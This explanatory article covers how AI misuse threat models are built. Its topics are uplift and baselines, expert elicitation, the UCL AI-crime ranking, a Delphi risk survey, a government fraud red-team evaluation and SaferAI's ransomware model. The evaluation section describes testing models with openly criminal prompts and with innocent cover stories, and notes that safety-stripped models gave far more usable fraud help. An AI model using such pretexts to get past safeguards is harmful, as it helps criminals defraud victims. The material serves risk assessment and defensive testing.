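# Combining expertise from different fields when setting AI threat models

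## What a threat model needs and which field knows it

In AI safety, a threat model is a structured account of who could cause harm with an AI system, by what steps, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Companies that build the most capable AI models use threat models to decide which abilities to test for before a release, and which results should lead them to add safeguards or hold a model back. Regulators need threat models for much the same reason.

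A threat model needs knowledge from different professions. Police and intelligence staff know offenders, while virologists, chemists and security engineers know where an attack tends to fail. Machine-learning researchers can assess what AI models can do. Hardly anyone has all of this knowledge. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the lack of experts who span AI and a field of harm as the reason for trying language models as additional estimators.

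The term "threat model" can cause misunderstanding in a mixed group. Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that in computer security, a threat model usually describes the adversaries, attack paths and defences around one particular target. A security engineer may therefore describe an attack when an AI researcher wants to know how much harm a new capability would add.

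### The basic terms, with fraud as the example

Suppose a gang clones a chief executive's voice with AI, phones the finance department and asks for an urgent transfer. A threat model of this fraud would list the kinds of gang that might try it and the steps involved: choosing a company, cloning the voice, getting past whoever checks payments, and moving the money before a bank can freeze it. It would also estimate the fraud's likelihood and the resulting loss. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists similar ingredients for misuse in general: what the system can do, which actors might use it and how, and what damage to expect.

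Criminals impersonated executives long before voice cloning, so some of this harm would happen without AI. The baseline is the estimated risk without meaningful help from AI. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in total risk, that comes from access to an AI system. Murray and colleagues base their baseline on attackers who make little or no use of AI, whereas Halstead and Righetti assume that AI stops improving. The second baseline already includes the harm from today's voice cloning, so it leaves less harm to count as uplift.

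A threshold turns a threat model into a rule for action. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards or scrutiny. For the gang, it might be the ability to hold a convincing ten-minute call in a cloned voice without human help. A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives a similar example, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that these terms have no universally accepted definitions.

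According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers mostly use capability thresholds because capability is easier to measure than risk. But every capability threshold rests on a judgement that the capability would lead to unacceptable harm if likely offenders had it, and the threshold may not specify who those offenders are. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers' risk work routinely leaves such assumptions implicit or poorly grounded, and proposes that developers write them down before testing begins.

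### Four factors and one product

For misuse, Murray and colleagues build the risk from four quantities, which in their simplest form multiply:

yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 gangs each try the voice fraud four times a year, one attempt in twenty works, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attempts, ten successes and $20 million in losses a year. Now suppose AI raises each factor by half.

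| Factor (invented numbers) | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 75 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7.5% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $3 million |
| Yearly harm | $20 million | about $101 million |

The total rises about fivefold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.06), which increases total risk by about $81 million. A team that measured only the change in the success rate would have put yearly harm at $30 million. Mistakes also multiply, so if four specialists each supply a figure twice the true one, the product is sixteen times too high.

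The factors can also change together. Suppose AI leaves the original 50 gangs as they were but draws in 100 amateurs, who also try four times a year but succeed only 1% of the time. The success rate across all attempts falls from 5% to about 2.3%, yet yearly harm rises from $20 million to $28 million. The experts who estimate the number of actors and those who estimate the success rate must therefore have the same actors in mind, even though they are likely to come from different professions.

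### Offenders and past cases

The number of actors and of attempts depends on who wants to do harm, what they can afford and what holds them back. Law enforcement has direct knowledge of this. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints from the public, attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour. Testing a model would not have revealed the forced labour, which matters for estimating the number of attempts. Where people type every message, labour limits how many victims a gang can work on, and the FBI describes scammers using AI to produce thousands of differing conversations quickly.

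Old cases also show what people did when they had the means. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, malicious programs that spread on their own between computers. Better security later made this too difficult for them. Halstead and Righetti infer that many would try again if AI made it easier.

Police data cover only detected and reported crime. In England and Wales, people reported only about one in seven frauds and one in fifteen computer misuse offences to the police or the national reporting centre in the year to September 2024, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales*. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, uses a household survey to include unreported crime, and estimated 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. But the survey leaves out crimes against businesses, which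 are the voice-cloning gang's victims.

Whether AI played a part is harder still to establish. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. AI-related losses in investment scams were $632 million out of more than $8.6 billion, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap between the two figures cannot prove it, since scams run without AI would leave the same gap. The average loss was about $145,000 per AI-related investment complaint, against $119,000 for all investment complaints. This difference is weak evidence of AI's effect on harm per successful scam, because the AI-related figure covers only victims who noticed the AI.

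There are very few case records for harms that hardly anyone has yet caused. Murray and colleagues treat the absence of recent biological attacks as an upper bound on that risk. This is reasonable for the baseline but much less informative about people who would try only once an attack became easier. Intelligence agencies may know more about such people but be unable to share it. Halstead and Righetti limited their analysis to economic damage partly because studying it relies less on classified information.

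### Technical obstacles

A domain scientist, a specialist in the field where the harm would occur, is the natural person to ask about the probability of success. That probability usually depends heavily on one or two hard steps. For destructive worms, the cybersecurity experts whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed broadly agreed that the obstacle is writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) powerful enough to spread without any action by the victim. Many thought this was at least ten times harder than the other tasks.

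Specialists can also tell when a number is wrong. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities with the reasons for each. They had secretly falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons for them, and the reviewer disputed all three. The result is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one reviewer in one field.

In biology the obstacle is often manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to large language models (LLMs) raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Someone who entered those figures in the formula as success rates would more than triple the expected harm. A laboratory scientist would object that a novice who answers correctly may still be far from able to grow a living culture. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*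 (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM. This is probably because sterile technique, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

Domain scientists tend to underestimate how fast AI is improving. Halstead and Righetti asked experts when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write worm-grade exploits, and the median answer was 2031. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in 2026, was far better at developing exploits than its predecessors, and the two researchers now call that forecast conservative. Specialists also know how a trained colleague would do the work, but this can be a poor guide to how it would be done by an amateur, or by a gang willing to fail nineteen times in twenty.

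None of the professions mentioned so far is clearly suited to estimating harm per success. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figure in their risk model themselves, reasoning that it depends more on economics than on knowledge of cyberattacks. Suitable sources would be a bank or an insurer for the voice fraud and an epidemiologist for a pathogen.

### Model ability

Machine-learning researchers know what a model can do, how reliably it does it and how fast scores are rising. They measure this mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A developer typically picks a benchmark score to represent a capability threshold and checks whether each new model reaches it.

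It is hard to infer harm from a benchmark score. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that many cybersecurity evaluations treat a solved task as direct evidence of risk, and leave out how attackers operate and what an attack would do to its victims. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups of experts interpreted the same set of hacking exercises differently, and the researchers called the distance between a test result and its real-world implications the "inference gap". A benchmark also contains no information about how many gangs exist or whether they would attempt an attack.

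### Joining the pieces

The developer's own safety team could fill in all four factors, and to some extent this happens. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides for threat-modelling workshops with outside specialists "where relevant", so the developer decides when they are relevant. A team in which nobody has dealt with offenders will have to guess the number of actors. The team also has an interest in the answer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) includes a warning that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

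An ordinary meeting brings in the missing people but wastes much of what they know. The first number someone gives pulls other people's estimates towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Halstead and Righetti withheld their own probabilities from respondents for this reason. Combining estimates helps because different people's errors partly cancel out, and they cancel much less when everyone has adjusted towards the same number. Vague wording can also make people appear to agree when they don't. A police analyst and a machine-learning researcher may both agree on "significant uplift" when one means 20% more fraud and the other means ten times as much.

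Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting estimates and reasons from experts so that others can compare, check and combine them. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, experts first work alone to answer precisely worded questions, then discuss and revise their answers, and a formula combines the revised figures. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. For example, an analyst might estimate 50 gangs, with 80% confidence that the true number is between 20 and 150.

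Such a range is only as reliable as the analyst's calibration. Analysts are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about one time in five, and their 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. Someone whose 90% intervals contain it only half the time is overconfident, however much they know about gangs or viruses. Checking calibration requires many questions with known answers, and so far there are few about severe AI misuse. An organiser can instead test experts on related questions, such as last year's fraud losses, but must then assume that experts who are well calibrated on those questions are also well calibrated on events that have never happened.

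## How mixed panels choose which AI risks to evaluate

Specialists have limited time, so a team has to pick a few threats from a long list before anyone estimates anything, and the threats it leaves out may never be tested. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, covered only three kinds of fraud when it examined 14 models, because experts had to check each set of tests (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*).

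To choose which AI risks to evaluate, a panel's organisers first gather candidate threats from past cases, research papers and the panel's own ideas. The panel then agrees on criteria, such as how much harm a threat would do and how easily an offender could carry it out, and rates every threat against them. Members discuss the ratings, rate the threats again, and pass the highest-ranked ones to the people who design tests.

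Real panels often skip a step, such as meeting in person or rating the threats a second time. At a 2019 workshop at University College London, people from policing, universities and companies discussed threats face to face but did not hold a second round of ratings. The 272 experts in a survey published in June 2026 completed three rounds, but they answered online and anonymously. Neither group chose tests afterwards.

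### The 2019 workshop on AI and crime

UCL brought 31 people together for two days in February 2019. Fourteen were academics, seven came from private companies and ten from the public sector, including the National Crime Agency (which pursues serious and organised crime in Britain), the College of Policing and the Home Office. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction, and delegates could add their own. The delegates looked up to 15 years ahead and worked in six groups, each with a mix of backgrounds.

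Every group judged the crimes on four criteria: harm to victims and society, gain for the criminal, how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. Delegates had to rate harm as though the crime had already succeeded, so that doubts about feasibility would not lower the harm score. It was sensible to keep harm and feasibility separate, because both are factors that a risk estimate later multiplies.

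For each criterion, the group had a grid of 16 squares, arranged in seven columns of one, two, three, four, three, two and one. Delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note and placed it on the grid, with the mildest on the left and the worst on the right, and moved the notes as new crimes came up. This is a simplified form of Q-sorting, in which a group has to decide which few items stand out at either end, without arguing over the exact order in the middle.

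The organisers then scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged near-duplicates, averaged the scores across groups and put the four criteria on a common scale. They combined them like this:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + criminal gain)

A crime could therefore rank high only if it was both likely to work and damaging. In *AI enabled future crime*, Greatrix counts 20 crimes in the final ranking, though the organisers also give the number as 18. Impersonation by fake audio or video came top, with high scores on all four criteria. The other five in the highest band were driverless vehicles as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Burglar robots and AI-assisted stalking ranked low, and forged art and music came last.

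Oddly, the formula allows a threat to become easier to carry out without becoming more severe. Suppose the voice-cloning fraud scored 1.5 for achievability, 1 for difficulty of defeat, 0.5 for harm and 1 for gain. The two sums are 2.5 and 1.5, so its severity is 1.5. If better software then made it very easy to clone a voice, the severity would still be 1.5, although more frauds would succeed.

Criminal profit is also hard to combine with harm in one rating. A large profit matters mainly because it attracts more criminals, which makes more attempts likely. The organisers were unsure how to weight the four criteria, and thought the "profit" from a terrorist attack was hardly comparable with the profit from embezzlement.

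Some of the criteria contained value judgements. Delegates gave AI-assisted stalking a low harm score because each case affects one person, even though they accepted that it could do that person extreme damage. A panel of people who work with victims might have scored it differently. Current events probably influenced the scores too. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator whose makers thought it might be too dangerous to release, which seemed to confirm the high achievability score for AI-written fake news.

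The workshop results cannot show how including police changed the outcome. Each group agreed on one placement for each crime, so there is no record of whether the police representatives saw a crime differently from the computer scientists in their group.

### How the ranking compares with later crime

Two of the highest-ranked crimes have since become familiar. The National Crime Agency's *Online Harms* (2026) describes offenders using AI to automate and tailor fraudulent emails at scale, which helps the emails get past filters. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a March 2025 workshop, reports that criminals have also used deepfake video to impersonate people and obtain bank transfers, with losses of tens of millions of pounds in some cases.

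The most serious omission from the 2019 list is child sexual abuse imagery, which had no entry of its own. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such material online, discovered 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse and put 65% of them in the most severe legal category. The workshop included people from the NCA, which investigates these crimes, so including the relevant profession evidently did not guarantee that a threat would reach the list.

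Forgery is more ambiguous. The delegates who ranked it last had paintings and music in mind, whereas the NCA reports that criminals use AI-made identity documents to commit fraud, launder money and smuggle people. The nearest entry on the 2019 list was tricking face recognition, which included altered passport photographs. Delegates placed it in the middle band because they expected it to lead only to small-scale crimes.

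The ranking also had no category for investment fraud, which accounted for most of the AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. The categories for tailored messages and impersonation would cover part of it, so how well the ranking did depends partly on how loosely one matches its categories to real cases.

There is also evidence that criminals have gained less from AI than the workshop's delegates feared. Researchers at Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde analysed a collection of 100 million posts from underground cybercrime forums and found that most cybercriminals lacked the skills or resources for real innovation. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, one of the most successful uses of AI was to hide patterns that defenders can often detect. The delegates in 2019 had ranked something similar, evading AI detection,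 in the lowest band, partly because they doubted it was achievable.

The forum findings are compatible with the NCA's. A gang can use AI to translate a scam script into another language without inventing anything, and the NCA describes translation tools widening the pool of victims. Forum posts may also miss successful gangs, who have little reason to discuss their methods. The NCA's assessment covers only online crime, so it can't show whether driverless vehicles are being used as weapons, and the workshop's 15-year period runs until 2034.

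### The survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, usually anonymously, over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

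The experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks, and again for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

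Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
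| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The ranking also depended on the question. When all the experts could pick three main concerns from the 24 risks, deliberate disinformation and "loss of consensus reality" (people no longer sharing a common set of facts) replaced competitive dynamics and false information in the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th by severity.

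Severity alone is also a poor guide to what to test. A developer can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but no test of a model will measure a race between companies or a concentration of economic power. The category of weapons and cyberattacks is testable in principle but very broad, ranging from a state's autonomous weapons to a lone amateur with a chatbot. Saeri and colleagues accepted such broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened the experts. They also did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, which matters to an organisation with a limited budget.

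### Who sat on the panel

To qualify, a person needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as at an AI research lab, think tank or government AI agency, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. A fraud detective or virologist with 20 years' experience but no work on AI would not have qualified.

The survey lists the type of employer for 227 panellists. Of these, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at companies developing the most advanced AI. The survey has no category for police or laboratory scientists. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, describes the panel as spanning all areas of AI risk and mentions corporate risk staff, AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers. Some of the many panellists listed as independent may once have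 been police officers or laboratory scientists, but probably only a few.

This matters most for weapons and cyberattacks, a category that 84 panellists considered within their expertise. The category combines malware with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a malware specialist gave a single answer that also covered a biological attack. The 21% in the table is therefore an estimate by people who study AI risk, rather than the view of those who know how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen.

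Recruitment may also have pushed the figures up. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 took part, and others signed up through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than the wider field, and that experts may be especially concerned about their own specialism.

It is unclear how much the panellists learned from one another, because the team published the final ratings without reporting how much they had changed between rounds. The form also carried over each person's earlier answers, so an unchanged rating would be only weak evidence that someone had reconsidered it and still agreed. The study's data are public, so others may be able to measure the changes.

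### High figures and the severity scale

A 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 risks is a startling result. The scale may have produced it, since several of its features push the figures up.

The financial threshold is low compared with the one for deaths, because treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000. Ordinary losses could also reach the threshold gradually. One panellist thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the damage from biased AI below $20 billion a year. At that rate, the damage would reach $100 billion in five years, so an expert who counted the cumulative total could rate discrimination as catastrophic without imagining any single disaster.

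The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial loss, which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which begins at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round it up or down. The team created the gap after a pilot test, when it raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

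The scale covered ten areas of harm, so an event could count as catastrophic for reasons other than money lost or deaths. Several areas had no numerical threshold for catastrophe, as with "global loss of privacy". Two experts who both answered 20% may therefore have had quite different events in mind.

Averaging can also make a minority view look like a common one. If one expert in five puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% and the rest put it at 5%, the average is 16%, an estimate none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Someone who is unsure how to divide 100 points among five boxes may well leave a few in the last one, which could help explain why no risk fell below 5%.

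Still, the experts were clearly responding at least partly to the risks themselves. They used the same scale for all 24 risks, yet gave six of them less than a 10% chance of catastrophe and dangerous capabilities more than twice that. They also lowered the figure for dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points when they imagined pragmatic mitigations. The scale probably inflated the figures overall more than it created the differences between them, so the survey is more useful for sorting risks into broad groups than for deciding whether any one risk is tolerable.

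Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. They find their results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so the estimates could differ by up to a factor of ten. They also warn against combining the risks. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the experts never estimated that chance, and the risks are probably correlated.

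The survey also lacks a baseline for judging how much risk AI adds. When Slattery (2026), one of its authors, announced the results in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. Grilo suggested that AI might have become associated with every risk simply because people were building it into everything. A cyberattack could cause $100 billion of damage without AI, so a high probability of such an attack does not show how much AI contributes. The business-as-usual scenario does not provide this baseline, because it assumes that AI keeps spreading.

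A risk can also get a low rating because the scale doesn't cover the kind of harm it involves. None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems, so the experts had to adapt the column for human rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the risk of harm to AI systems out of their charts and cautioned against concluding from its low rating that it is unimportant.

A forced sort like UCL's would have spread the 24 risks out, because only one could occupy the worst square. But one risk has to go there even if all of them are trivial, so a risk's position would not have corresponded to any number of deaths or dollars lost.

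### Police input into AI evaluation

In Britain, police can contribute to AI testing more directly than through surveys. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes how government specialists in serious crime inform its research. Institute staff also run exercises in which experts play criminals using an AI model, to find kinds of attack that nobody had thought to test.

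Outside researchers wanted the police to contribute more regularly. In March 2025, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published *AI and Serious Online Crime*, which concluded that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating. CETaS called for police intelligence assessments to inform AI testing systematically, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce* adds that CETaS wanted the National Crime Agency (NCA) to produce these assessments regularly and the AI Security Institute to make fraud an immediate priority. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reports that the NCA promised to "closely examine" the recommendations.

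The institute published its fraud study in February 2026. The study fits the recommendation, but CETaS may not have prompted it. The government had already named fraud as a concern when it announced the criminal misuse team.

Mai and colleagues held workshops with police and policy officials at six points. The officials checked the list of stages in a fraud, the choice of scenarios, the profiles of offenders, the wording of the prompts and the scoring scale, and scored some of the models' answers themselves. The team chose romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft because these frauds were common, damaging and different from one another, and because AI might make them easier. The team paired each fraud with three types of offender, from an unskilled individual to an organised group, making nine variants.

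Each test took a model through six stages of a crime, from planning to reaching more victims, with two prompts at each stage. The prompts were openly criminal in half the tests and gave the user an innocent cover story, such as preparing a presentation on security, in the rest. About 88% of answers were refusals or too generic to use, and 5.6% included material a fraudster could use immediately. That share was 22.5% for two models that outsiders had modified to remove their safety training. Of the three frauds, models helped most with impersonating a chief executive, although the scores were still low.

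The team also compared the officials' scores with scores from two AI models and had the better model grade more than 20,000 test configurations, so the grading took little expert time. On whether an answer was usable, human experts agreed with one another at 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the AI grader agreed with them at 0.72. On whether an answer went beyond what a web search would find, the experts agreed with one another at 0.76 and the AI grader agreed with them at 0.79.

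The answers to the second question, about the baseline, were poorly supported because nobody ran the searches. The scores depended on the experts' sense of what a criminal could find online, and officers see what offenders did, which may be a poor guide to what they could have found. The offender profiles mattered little because the models gave much the same answers whatever the offender's skill. An organised group could probably do far more with an answer than a beginner could, but the tests did not measure that.

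The study also left out the threat that ranked first in 2019. As the AI Security Institute acknowledges in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the study covered only text, so its tests of chief-executive fraud included no cloned voice or fake video. The newest models it tested date from 2025, and the team made only simple attempts to get round their safeguards. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what a determined gang could do with a model from late 2026.

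If evaluators choose scenarios by how common a crime already is, they also favour frauds that work well without AI and can miss new ones. The Accelerated Capability Environment's *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI* describes reports that the Home Office commissioned to anticipate how criminals might use new AI products. Evaluators would also benefit from knowing which products criminals use now, but Mai and colleagues found that incident reports rarely name the AI model involved. CETaS recommended that police log every AI tool that criminals misuse and that a new taskforce keep the records in a central database.

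## Splitting a threat into questions and assigning them to fields

A team that has chosen a threat can break it into the steps that must happen before anyone is harmed and ask about each step separately, so that nobody has to guess at the whole. Banks, for example, know how fast they can freeze a transfer but have no special knowledge of how convincing a cloned voice will be next year.

Each question assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For the gang that clones a chief executive's voice, the chain might look like this, again with invented numbers:

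| Question | Who would know | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gang reach an employee who can start a payment? | Fraud investigators | 50% | 50% |
| If so, does the employee believe the call? | Fraud investigators and machine-learning researchers | 25% | 37.5% |
| If so, does the payment get past the company's checks? | Auditors | 50% | 50% |
| If so, does the gang move the money before a bank freezes it? | Banks | 80% | 80% |
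| Whole fraud | | 5% | 7.5% |

The overall probability of success is the product of the answers:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

These totals match the success rates in the earlier example, but now we can see that AI helps at only one step. The remedy could be at a different step. If companies tightened their checks so that a third of the fraudulent payments got through instead of half, the success rate would fall back to 5%.

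Experts have to estimate each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose half of all gangs can complete both of two steps and the other half can complete neither. Each step has a 50% success rate on its own, so an expert who forgot the condition would multiply the two rates and put the chance of completing both steps at 25%. The correct figure is 50%, because every gang that completes the first step also completes the second.

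### Alternative routes

Attackers often have more than one way to get something done. Suppose the gang can also send a forged invoice. If the two methods work independently of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If the two attempts are independent, a gang with a 5% chance of success by phone and a 4% chance by invoice has an 8.8% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95 × 0.96). But a failed phone call may put the company on its guard, so that the gang effectively gets only one attempt. Murray and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which choosing one route closes the others. The probability is then between 4% and 5%, depending on how often gangs choose each method. Somebody who knows how companies react to a suspicious call should decide which rule applies, because the first gives about twice the probability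 of the second.

The total doesn't account for routes that nobody listed. Modellers can allow for them with a "leak", a small probability that the attack succeeds in some way they did not think of. Murray and colleagues left the leak out to keep their models simple, so their estimates will be too low if attackers find new methods.

### How far to split

Narrow questions are easier to answer, and they fit benchmarks, which also test narrow skills. They can also help identify what holds attackers back. For the destructive worms that Halstead and Righetti studied, it was one hard technical step. Another GovAI study, *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, found no single technical bottleneck for an attack causing $100 billion in damage. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than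 any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The study traced two ways of doing this and found that the obstacle was coordinating people with different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. Testing whether a model can write exploits would therefore reveal little about this threat, and it might be better to ask a military planner than a security engineer.

But a threat can be split into too many questions. An expert can use past intrusions to judge whether a state's hackers will get into a network, without knowing how each intrusion happened. If the organisers ask about each method separately, they will miss some methods, and experts may have different methods in mind when they answer. Multiplying their figures may then give a probability for an attack that nobody would carry out.

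Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it. They also keep a step whole if there are records of how often it succeeds but not of how attackers do it. They drop steps that an attacker could skip and steps that would count the same failure twice.

### SaferAI's nine models

The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts Murray and colleagues' method among a few publications that have become the foundation for modelling AI-enabled risks. Their organisation, SaferAI, used the method to model nine kinds of cyberattack and published the models in December 2025.

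SaferAI sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, which gave 560 combinations. It kept those that were common, realistic and likely to become more dangerous with AI, and refined the list with four cybersecurity experts. The resulting nine scenarios range from an amateur who alters invoices to a state espionage unit stealing weapons designs. Two pairs of scenarios each vary only the size of the target, a company in one pair and an electricity supplier in the other, so that SaferAI could see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. Favouring common attacks makes new kinds less likely to be included, which Murray and colleagues accept because they are modelling only the next 12 months.

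For each scenario, SaferAI first estimated the baseline from police and government reports, security companies' data and individual cases. A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each model, and SaferAI usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. It acknowledges that reviewers may anchor on a finished model and would have produced different figures if they had built it themselves.

The ransomware model shows how rough a baseline can be. In this scenario, a gang of about ten people with around $1 million breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands money. To count such gangs, SaferAI started from about 700 criminal groups that use ransomware supplied by larger operators, and narrowed them down:

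- about 200 are ten-person gangs
- 40% of those attack companies of this size, leaving 80
- 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, leaving 32
- 29% of those get in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, leaving about ten

SaferAI put the plausible range at one to 40 gangs. Its sources disagreed about what share of attackers both steal and encrypt data, and it chose 40% as the most directly usable figure. That figure covers ransomware attacks in general, but SaferAI expects ten-person gangs to do both more often than smaller groups. If the share were 80%, the estimate would be about 19 gangs instead of ten.

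The number of attacks per gang is also uncertain. SaferAI calculated from the working time per attack that a gang could manage at most about 150 a year. It got 350 when it worked backwards from the number of successful attacks. It settled on 200, which is more than the maximum from its first calculation.

For the probability of success, SaferAI used the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 broad objectives. It could have modelled one typical company network in detail, but there is little data at that level and experts would have faced an unmanageable number of questions. The six hardest steps had these baseline probabilities:

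| Step | Baseline probability |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 70% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Carrying out the damage | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% |

None of these looks like much of an obstacle, but together they leave each attempt with only about a 3% chance of yielding a ransom. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would collect at most about 65 ransoms a year.

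To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI needed a measure of what a model can do. It considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench uses exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. It then asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest a model could solve, and to estimate each factor for attackers who had that model.

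A computer simulation combines the answers. It draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies these values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times to show how widely the loss could vary.

### The human panel

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine accepted. They worked only on the ransomware scenario, and the estimates for the other eight scenarios came from AI-simulated experts. Comparisons between the nine therefore depend heavily on simulated answers.

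SaferAI did not ask the experts about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, which left ten factors. Each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers and a written reason, and there were two rounds, so one expert could supply up to 400 numbers. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

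Splitting the attack into steps showed where the AI helped the gang, which a single total would have hidden. With the best AI of late 2025, most of the improvement in the gang's chance of success came from gaining higher access rights. The improvement was spread more evenly over the steps with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

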